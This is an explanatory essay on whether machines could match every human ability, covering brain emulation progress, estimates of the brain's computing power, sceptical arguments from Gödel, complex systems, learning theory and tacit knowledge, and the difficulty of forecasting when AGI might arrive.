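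The line between computing and merely obeying laws is also less sharp than the domino example suggests. Sceptics often cite the governor on a steam engine, which uses spinning weights to keep the speed steady and has no steps or symbols. But Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, notes that many parts of analogue computers, which calculate with continuous quantities, work on the same principle. Simon defends the computational view, though he acknowledges the worry that it is a fashion, since people also compared the brain to a steam engine when steam engines were the most impressive machines around.

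Brette's objection can also be avoided without settling what the brain does. He classes deep learning models, the large artificial neural networks behind present-day AI, as algorithms. These models now write software and help prove theorems, so an algorithm is enough for at least those abilities, whether or not the brain uses one. Nobody knows yet whether algorithms are enough for everything people do.

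### Body chemistry and emotion

The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski raises a different objection in *The brain is not a computer*. She thinks the brain's signals are too chemically complex, too slow and too closely tied to the body to reduce to the yes-or-no logic of computers. On her account, consciousness begins with feeling and depends on the chemistry of the whole body. She draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who traced basic emotions such as fear, rage, care and play to the brainstem, which evolved long before the cortex. She also cites Mark Solms, who holds that people and animals can be conscious without any cortex.

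Even if Panksepp and Solms are right about where feeling comes from, it isn't clear that this counts against simulation. The brainstem is as physical as the cortex. Computers use yes-or-no switches, but they combine them into numbers to represent graded quantities, as weather programs do with temperature and humidity. Slow signals are, if anything, easier to simulate than fast ones. The claim that machines could match everything humans achieve is also about what machines do, not what they feel. But emotion affects what people do, and a model that left it out would probably make odd decisions, so the model would need something that plays the same role.

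Olkowski's point about chemistry is stronger as a warning about how much a simulation has to include. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in which researchers activated neurons with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules of this kind, and according to the report no simulation of the worm accounts for them.

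### How far simulation has got

Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that gives the right outputs by whatever means, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the causes inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

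The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after about fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope images of several animals. Forty years later, nobody has a complete working model of the worm. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes a researcher on OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, as saying that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

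OpenWorm's simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the neurons to the body. The worm therefore cannot react to what it senses, and it doesn't learn or find its way by smell or temperature. In BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, 136 neurons drive a body with 96 muscles through simulated fluid, and what the body senses there feeds back to the neurons. The model reproduces the zigzag path that a real worm takes towards an attractive chemical. It leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and every other behaviour, and its developers checked only five of the neuron models against electrical recordings from real cells. They adjusted the properties of the connections until the network's overall activity looked right.

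A third approach ignores the biology. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The networks could predict up to about twenty seconds ahead, but only neural activity, without senses, a body or behaviour. Based on how quickly extra data reduced the errors, Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

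Research on the fruit fly has come further in some ways, even though the fly's brain is far larger. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an entire adult female brain, which has between 130,000 and 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 another group added a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Whole-brain models built on the female diagram have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what certain circuits do when a fly feeds or grooms itself. But a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, and it doesn't directly show how strongly each one affects the next. Measuring this for every possible pair would take nearly 20 billion tests. Only about 0.01% of the pairs are connected, so if the rest can safely be ignored, about two million would need testing. Brain models in general still leave out most of the slower chemical signals, and many have no body or surroundings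 to interact with.

Some of the most lifelike results come from modelling a single behaviour. A team studying young zebrafish modelled the circuit that keeps the fish in place when the scene around it moves, and put the model in a swimming robot, which held its position in flowing water by sight alone. The model represents each group of neurons by a single average firing rate and reproduces none of the fish's other behaviours.

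In mammals the work has barely started. The largest mouse sample mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. The mapped human sample is of similar size, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain have run on large computer clusters, but they use greatly simplified neurons and mostly show that the hardware can run models that large. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

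They think a central unanswered question is how much biological detail a faithful model needs. The worm is a good animal for studying this because it is small enough to measure almost completely. Even in the worm, 40% to 50% of the connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex, and nobody yet knows how much that matters.

### How much computing power a brain is worth

Engineers measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic calculations, such as additions or multiplications, that a machine does each second. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and concluded that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is plausibly enough to match what a human brain does. The first figure is ten trillion, and the second is ten thousand times larger.

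The usual way to get such a number is to count the signals that pass between neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends a signal across each of its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark made a rough estimate in 2017:

- about 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ synapses each = 10¹⁵ synapses
- 10¹⁵ synapses × one signal a second = 10¹⁵ signals a second
- 10¹⁵ signals × one operation each = 10¹⁵ operations a second

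All three inputs are uncertain, and errors in them multiply. Carlsmith collected many estimates made the same way, including those by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse each second | Value of each signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 operation | 10¹⁵ |
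| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 operation | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits | about 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 (upper bound) | 10¹⁴ | about 200 | 1,000 calculations | about 10¹⁹ |

The units differ, so the totals are only loosely comparable. Carlsmith thinks many of the older estimates assume too high a firing rate. Neurons can fire very fast, but they can't all do it at once, because firing uses energy. In the fruit fly, some sensory neurons exceed 200 signals a second, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that the brain's energy supply limits the average to about four signals a second.

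The number of operations needed for each signal is harder to estimate, because it depends on which biological details matter. If a synapse does little more than pass on a signal at a certain strength, one or a few operations are enough. If the branches of the receiving neuron combine signals in complicated ways, as Kurzweil allowed, each signal might need a thousand. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a brain model would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if it tracked only populations of neurons and 10⁴³ if it tracked single molecules. Carlsmith noticed that some experts accept a simple model until someone shows that it fails, while others assume that all the complexity matters until someone shows that it doesn't.

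More data might not settle the matter quickly. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of an old microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns, but the methods didn't reveal how the chip processes information. Neuroscientists trying to learn what a synapse contributes face a much harder version of the same problem.

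Another check on Carlsmith's range scales up from a part of the brain whose job engineers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the work of the retina takes about 10⁹ calculations a second, which he scaled up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this less weight because the retina may not be typical. He also considered the brain's energy use. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 10²² bits a second. Overall, he judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹.

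These figures are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, and a cleverly designed machine might need much less. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks it takes to bridge a river by studying the one bridge already there. Counting its bricks gives a number that would be enough, but a better architect might use half as many.

Computers had already reached that range when he wrote. In 2020 a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10¹⁷. Memory is often a tighter limit than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that one of the latest chips could do the arithmetic for a simplified mouse brain in real time, but the model would need one to two terabytes of memory and the chip holds 288 gigabytes. Several chips together would have enough memory, but they would have to exchange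 data fast enough to keep the simulation running in real time.

A machine with enough speed and memory would still need the right program, and Carlsmith left open how hard that program would be to create. If the program has to learn its abilities, that can take far more computation than using them. One image-recognition network he mentioned needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to learn how.

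## What are the strongest arguments that some human abilities are out of reach?

An ability could be out of a machine's reach for several reasons. There might be no step-by-step procedure that produces it, or the procedure might take longer than the age of the universe to run. Or the procedure might run quickly enough, but no machine could learn it from a realistic amount of data. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorted the best-known arguments against language models along these lines and found that surprisingly many are about learning, even when they sound like claims about what is computable. An argument about learning can rule out one way of building a machine without showing that machines can't match everything humans achieve.

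### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems, so a computer can list the theorems one by one. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any such system F that can express ordinary arithmetic, there is a sentence G about whole numbers that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. F would then be inconsistent, meaning that it proves both a statement and its denial. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, which makes G true.

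The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961, and Roger Penrose developed it in two books. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Jonathan Simon summarises it roughly as follows:

1. For any consistent formal system that can express arithmetic, a human can come to know that its sentence G is true.
2. A formal system can come to know something only by proving it.
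3. A consistent system cannot prove its own G.
4. So for every such system there is something that a human can know and the system cannot, and no human mind is equivalent to one.

A computer that runs a fixed program and prints theorems counts as a formal system here, so if the argument works, no digital computer can match everything a human mathematician can do.

The weak point is the first premise. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F itself can normally prove that much. To assert G, a person has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that the small systems in logic textbooks are consistent. But the argument concerns a system that captures everything a human mathematician could ever prove, and nobody has written down such a system or shown that it would be consistent. Confidence can also be mistaken. Gottlob Frege spent years building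 a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

So a mathematician could be equivalent to a machine whose G she cannot recognise as true. Or her reasoning could be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. Turing noted in 1947 that these theorems limit machines that never make mistakes, but leave open how intelligent a machine could be if it were fallible. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness to language models, accepts that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if it is a finite system of this kind. Even Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent philosophical critic of AI, rejected arguments based on Gödel, according to Topper.

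If Lucas and Penrose were right, digital computers could not match every human ability, but other kinds of machine still might. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows that human thought may be a kind of computation that a Turing machine cannot do. Simon points out that coping with a complicated world might need only computable abilities, even if recognising the truth of certain sentences about numbers needs something more.

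### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have a more practical objection. They are strict materialists, so they have no quarrel with the idea that the brain is physical. Their argument, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restated for the age of large language models, goes like this:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
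2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
3. People can build only partial and approximate models of complex systems.
4. So no program will reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

A complex system, as they define it, has parts that affect one another, energy flowing in and out, behaviour that depends on context, and a range of possible states that itself changes over time. They argue that such a system is not ergodic, meaning that watching one case for a long time does not give the same averages as looking at many cases at once.

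A gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters illustrates the idea. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over a huge number of players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money after two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. Over many rounds, almost everybody goes broke, but a few players become so rich that the average still rises.

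Machine learning works best when new cases resemble the training data. If human life keeps producing situations that differ from all earlier ones, good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance later. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that the machine will fail, and people have no guarantee either. Peters's gamble is also predictable with a line of arithmetic, even though it is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this and reply that real complex systems lack such regularity. The third premise therefore needs support from something other than non-ergodicity.

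They also answer the argument from physics. They call Deutsch's principle a conjecture and say that, even if true, it would help only someone who already had the right equations and the brain's starting state. That starting state is the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings that keep exchanging energy and information with them, which nobody could measure in full. But Chalmers and others have argued that a useful model could leave out most of this detail.

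Their last reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world, and could not predict that world. This objection seems to me much weaker than they think, because a person's life is also one path through an unpredictable world. A simulated engineer who was surprised as often as a real one would still be as good an engineer.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that their position is compatible with simulation being possible in principle, because they claim that nobody will ever obtain the model it would require. They therefore deny the eventuality claim but not the possibility claim.

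Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a practical obstacle, which does not justify the word "cannot". Nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully, but it does not follow that no method of doing so could exist. Landgrebe and Smith have no impossibility result comparable to the proof that no procedure can tell which programs will stop. They cite great physicists who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever appear, but hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, and their descendants invented it. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which known physical laws rule out, but no known law rules out AGI.

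Rapaport adds that people often build things they cannot fully analyse, and Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of complex systems include steam engines. Rapaport also argues that a model must leave things out to be useful, because an agent that tried to account for everything would never act. People drive with a very incomplete picture of the road, and a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than they do.

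Simon's reply is more formal. He reconstructs two arguments from Landgrebe and Smith's work, and calls the first the Coping Argument:

1. Some complex systems are impossible for a computer to model accurately enough to give reliable predictions.
2. People cope with a world full of such systems.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of those systems that accurately.
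4. So brains are not computers.

Simon objects that "cope" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If it means doing as well as someone with reliable models, the second premise is false, because people don't cope. Storms and financial crashes regularly take them by surprise. If it means something less demanding, the third premise is false, because rough calculations may be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument fails but deny that it is theirs.

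The second reconstruction, the Emulation Argument, applies the same idea to the brain. If the brain is one of the systems that nobody can model adequately, then nobody can emulate it, and so it isn't a computer. Simon distinguishes copying a particular brain from producing a working brain of the same general kind. Copying a particular brain may be impossible, but that would not show that brains don't compute. Producing a working brain may be possible without a model that predicts any particular person, just as a synthesiser can play a piece even though nobody could reproduce every vibration of one evening's piano recital.

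Landgrebe and Smith argue that human mathematics can capture only regular patterns, so it cannot produce even a rough model of intelligence as a whole, and they say they never asked for a perfect one. Evidence can bear on this claim, because they predict that machines will fail tests built from constantly renewed material they have never seen. For now, they point to flaws in existing tests. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, it found serious faults in 59.4% of them and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. Leaked answers inflate a model's score, though, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. On a harder test with unpublished code, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith say that none of this proves their thesis, and they accept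 that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent leaks.

### A proof that learning is infeasible

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have a mathematical proof, which Landgrebe and Smith lack. They grant that human thought is a form of computation and that a program with human abilities exists in principle. But they argue that nobody could find it by training a machine on examples of human behaviour, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

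"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a human might do in it. She has to produce a program, below some maximum size, that responds to situations in a human-like way, but the pass mark is extremely low. Suppose there are 100 possible responses to each situation and humans might give any of five. A program that picks at random will be right 5% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's has to do only slightly better. She also doesn't have to produce a passing program on every attempt.

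The proof compares her task with an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of ones and zeros, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. It sounds easy, but a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no efficient method can do it. "Efficient" here means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the strings. The argument then has four steps:

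1. Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method.
2. Someone could give it the labelled strings from the puzzle, then test the program it produced on fresh strings. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if not, the second.
3. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible.
4. So Dr Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that look human only in undemanding tests.

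Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the second step. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on the strings in the puzzle, which could follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is much more structured; for example, a person's chess moves nearly always obey the rules of chess. The proof shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. To reach the conclusion about AGI, someone would have to show that no efficient method can learn human behaviour in particular.

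Guerzhoy argues that nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. But a network that Ilya Sutskever helped to build did that in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

He considers ways of repairing the proof. One relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody could work out the method from examples. Human behaviour might therefore include something unlearnable. But the task may become much easier if the data include the person's working, and if the data leave out a secret key, failing to guess it isn't an interesting failure. A repaired proof would also need an exact mathematical definition of "human-like". And it would have to account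 for learning methods that start with assumptions suited to their subject, as the networks used for photographs do. Children presumably start with suitable assumptions about people.

Even a repaired proof would have another difficulty, because Dr Ingenia has to reproduce what humans would do, whereas the possibility claim is about doing things as well as humans can. A chess program that wins with moves no human would consider would fail her test, as would a surgical robot that found a safer way to operate. An engineer who wants a capable machine could reward good results, whether or not the machine gets them the way people do.

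In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from the fact that people exist. If producing creatures that can use language were as hard as the sceptics think, their appearance on Earth would be almost unbelievably lucky, unless computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. He admits that a selection effect could explain the luck. Shulman and Bostrom found the same weakness in Chalmers's argument from evolution.

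None of this proves that learning will work, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that anyone who calls AGI inevitable should explain how people will find the program. They meant their theorem to cast doubt on whether building AGI is practical, but as it stands, it doesn't show that even current methods will fail.

### Bodies and tacit skill

Some human knowledge is hard to put into any data at all. A cyclist cannot explain how to balance well enough for a beginner to ride away on the strength of the explanation. Dreyfus built much of his criticism of AI on this kind of know-how, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

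1. Human expertise depends on skills that people acquire through their bodies, in particular situations, and cannot fully describe.
2. A computer can use only what somebody has encoded for it.
3. Nobody can encode what nobody can describe.
4. So computers will not have human expertise.

Dreyfus's best evidence came from programs that stored knowledge as explicit statements. The most ambitious was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense one fact at a time. Topper quotes Dreyfus's observation that such a program takes longer to find the relevant facts as it stores more of them, while a person who knows a subject well finds them faster. Lenat proposed to fix this by adding facts about how to use the other facts. Topper thinks Dreyfus was right about this sort of AI, which most researchers have since abandoned.

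Peter J. Denning, a computer scientist best known for his work on virtual memory, makes an argument similar to Dreyfus's in *Turing's Mistake* (Denning, 2026), which the publisher's listings dated to July 2026. He blames Turing for the belief that intelligence can exist in software without a body. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that machines cannot learn: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. After 40 years of work, Cyc had 25 million entries but still lacked enough common sense to make programs into experts.

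Denning also raises what he calls the representation problem. A computation needs data in a physical form that a machine can recognise, and nobody knows what to measure in a human body to capture tacit knowledge, such as the skill of a virtuoso violinist who can play beautifully but cannot tell a pupil how to do it.

But the pupil sometimes becomes a virtuoso without ever getting a complete description of the skill. She listens, tries, hears what went wrong and tries again. A machine can learn in a similar way. A neural network can learn to recognize faces without being given rules for it, by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its answers improve. Its developers usually cannot say what each number contributes. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge that people won't be able to read. If so, the second premise is false, because a machine can use knowledge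 that nobody has put into words.

The remaining claim is that a machine's tacit knowledge will always be of the wrong kind because the machine has no living body. Some skills surely need a body of some sort, and a model trained only on text has never held a violin. This is a reason to doubt that text alone is enough, but a weaker reason to doubt that a robot with good hands and ears could learn with years of practice. Dreyfus thought that even an AI in a robot would not be "embodied" in his sense, and Topper could not work out what that sense was. Unless lacking this kind of embodiment would make the robot fail at some task, the lack does not prevent machines from matching human abilities.

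Dreyfus also complained, fairly, that when early AI programs failed, researchers always concluded that they needed new techniques, never that the whole project might be mistaken. He thought that whether intelligence can be computed was an empirical question, and that decades of failure were evidence against the idea. By the same standard, as Topper says, the success of neural networks is evidence for it.

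### Why the Chinese room is a different argument

Denning also says that a robot could never grasp how a musician feels while playing, and that language models manipulate words without understanding them. Both claims may be true, but they are about a machine's inner life, and a concert audience could not tell from the music whether the robot grasped that feeling.

The most famous argument of this kind is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to match the shapes he receives with other shapes, which he passes back. The people outside think a fluent speaker wrote the answers, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer running the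 same program would do.

Philosophers have argued about Searle's conclusion ever since, but he assumes in the story that the program's answers are good enough for it to seem to understand. His argument therefore cannot show that a program is unable to answer questions, write contracts or diagnose illnesses. Searle also did not think that machines in general were incapable of thought. Rapaport quotes him as saying that our bodies and brains are themselves machines.

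Consciousness would matter to whether machines could match everything humans achieve if some task required it. Someone might argue that nobody can comfort a grieving friend well without having felt grief. But they would also have to show that a machine without feelings would say or do the wrong thing, and that mistake would be evidence of a limit on machines whether or not consciousness explained it. Penrose does argue that a task requires consciousness. He thinks conscious understanding lets mathematicians do something that computers can't, and the part of his argument that bears on machines' abilities is the part about Gödel.

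Whether machines can feel or understand matters a great deal for other reasons, such as how people ought to treat them.

### Can a machine originate anything?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", a remark that Guerzhoy treats as perhaps the earliest scepticism about systems like language models. The engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Later critics turned this caution into a general argument:

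1. A computer does only what its programmers order it to do.
2. To originate something is to produce what nobody already knew how to produce.
3. So a computer never originates anything.

The first premise is true if it means that a computer follows its program. But programmers can write a program that searches or learns, and they may not know what it will find. DeepMind's Go program beat Lee Sedol, though the people who wrote it could not have. Turing answered Lovelace in 1950 by saying that machines often surprised him. He also asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work had not grown from what they had been taught.

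Mathematics is a good place to test the objection, because a proof is either valid or not, and experts can usually tell whether it is new. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. A month earlier, the company had claimed that the same model produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

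Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This is a strong check that doesn't require trusting OpenAI or its model. A mathematician still needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper and that nobody had proved it before. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so those are weak evidence until other mathematicians have checked them. The company's announcement alone does not settle the Navier–Stokes claim either.

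A mathematician developed the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and a certificate of validity doesn't show which of them deserves credit for the important ideas.

The best-known example from biology also raises the question of who deserves credit. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Laboratory tests can establish what an enzyme does, but determining who discovered it would require examining what the researchers told Claude and what Claude added. If the key idea was already in their messages, the episode provides little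 evidence about originality.

A single new, valid proof from a machine would refute the claim that computers originate nothing, and the formally checked manuscripts make that claim very hard to defend. A critic can still make the narrower claim that machines solve problems people have posed but do not come up with the theories that open a new field. Hassabis's Einstein Test, with its 1911 cut-off, is designed to test that narrower claim. Failing it would show a limit of the system tested, but to show that no machine could ever pass, a critic would need to identify something Einstein's brain did that no other physical system can do.

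## Why does knowing that it is possible not tell us when?

In any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday, because a year has at most 366 days. This proves that such a pair exists but doesn't identify them. Mathematicians call this an existence proof. Researchers who think AGI is possible often treat the human brain as an existence proof for intelligence, since matter arranged in the right way already does everything people do.

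The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the brain with birds, bats and insects, which showed long before anyone built an aeroplane that heavy things can fly. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote him as saying that such examples should give engineers "great confidence" of matching them "in short order". Birds were good reason to be confident that engineers could build a flying machine, but people had watched them for all of history, and nothing about them indicated that the first aeroplane would fly in 1903.

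Engineers can know that the brain works without knowing how to build a machine that matches it, what the machine would cost, or how many ideas they still lack. The timing depends heavily on the number of missing ideas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that useful ideas turn up at random, on average once every ten years. If researchers need one more, they have a 63% chance of getting it within a decade. If they need four, and can find each only after the one before, the chance is about 2%.

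### Predicting a discovery without making it

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that no forecasting method could fill this gap. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that new knowledge strongly affects the course of history. Nobody can use scientific methods to predict what people will come to know, he argued, because knowing it today would mean it had already been discovered. He concluded that nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

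In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because stating the prediction already requires the concept. In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented it.

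But without picturing a wheel, the forecaster could still have predicted when a device would let one person move a load that now takes ten. Forecasts of AGI work like this. The definition of HLMI, for example, covers what the machines can do and what they cost, but not how they work. H. G. Wells made this kind of forecast in *Anticipations* (1901), where he wrote that a successful aeroplane would fly and land safely "very probably before 1950". He had no design, only a rough idea of what experimenters were doing at the time, and his prediction came true 47 years before that date.

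Popper allowed for some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. Taken strictly, his conclusion would still rule out predicting the date of AGI, because that date depends on new knowledge. But his reasoning shows only that nobody can know an idea before it is discovered. Someone could still estimate a 60% chance that the ideas AGI requires will be discovered by 2060, just as a locksmith can predict that she will probably open a safe within the hour without knowing the combination.

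The best evidence about when a discovery will come would be a list of the remaining steps, but Popper's argument rules out a complete list when some steps depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Forecasters have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how long similar problems took to solve and how fast funding and computing power are growing. That evidence can support an estimate of how likely the discovery is by a given date, though the probability is usually spread over many years.

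### Flight and fission

Even people very close to a breakthrough have badly misjudged when it would come. In 1901 Wilbur Wright's gliders were producing far less lift than published tables predicted. In a 1908 speech in Paris, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Other accounts have him saying "not within our lifetime" or "a thousand years", so the exact figure is uncertain, but he was clearly pessimistic. Within months the brothers had built a small wind tunnel and made better tables of their own, and they flew in December 1903.

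The *New York Times* made a worse prediction in October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wrights flew. After a rival machine built by Samuel Langley fell into the Potomac, an editorial suggested that a flying machine might take between one million and ten million years to develop. The writer based this estimate partly on how long evolution takes to give a bird wings.

In the most quoted case from nuclear physics, Ernest Rutherford said in a September 1933 speech that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to *The Times* of London. He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he was right about those, since nearly all the protons missed and the process used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard was annoyed by the report and soon afterwards thought of a chain reaction, in which each split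 atom releases neutrons that split others. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved one in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

In early 1939, soon after news of uranium fission reached America, Fermi himself called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said 10%, according to Szilard's later recollections. That was not a failed prediction, because things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but people often retell the story as Fermi being 90% sure that a chain reaction was impossible less than four years before he achieved one. Fermi also took the possibility seriously enough to test it, and experiments that spring showed that fission does release neutrons.

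These stories are a biased sample, because people remember an expert's doubts when success soon follows and don't collect the doubts that turned out to be justified. Experts have also been too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades, and no fusion power station exists yet. These cases show that an expert can be very wrong about the near future, but they can't show how often this happens, or that experts are usually too pessimistic.

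The airplane and the nuclear reactor also show that having a natural example has little to do with when people build something. The Wrights could watch birds, but Fermi knew of no natural chain reaction. One had occurred about two billion years ago in a uranium deposit in Gabon, but nobody found the traces until 1972.

### What evolution can add

David Chalmers's argument from evolution looks like a way to get more out of the brain's existence, because it concerns how hard the brain was to produce. Shulman and Bostrom set out one version roughly as follows:

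1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Only the fourth step concerns timing, and "before too long" doesn't specify how long. Shulman and Bostrom don't challenge that step and concentrate on the second and third. The third depends on optimism about engineers, which needs support from something other than evolution.

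The selection effect raised against Chalmers also applies to the second step. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone able to ask the question would live on a planet where evolution had produced it.

How serious the problem is depends on what people can infer from their own existence, which is disputed. Under one rule, the self-indication assumption, a person should favour theories on which more observers exist. There would be more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so this rule strongly supports the second step. Some philosophers object that it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if picked at random from the observers who actually exist. This rule doesn't favour a theory just because it implies more observers, so the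 evidence has to come from the history of life on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that on views of this second kind, the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But it rules out many particular ways in which that could be true, so evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

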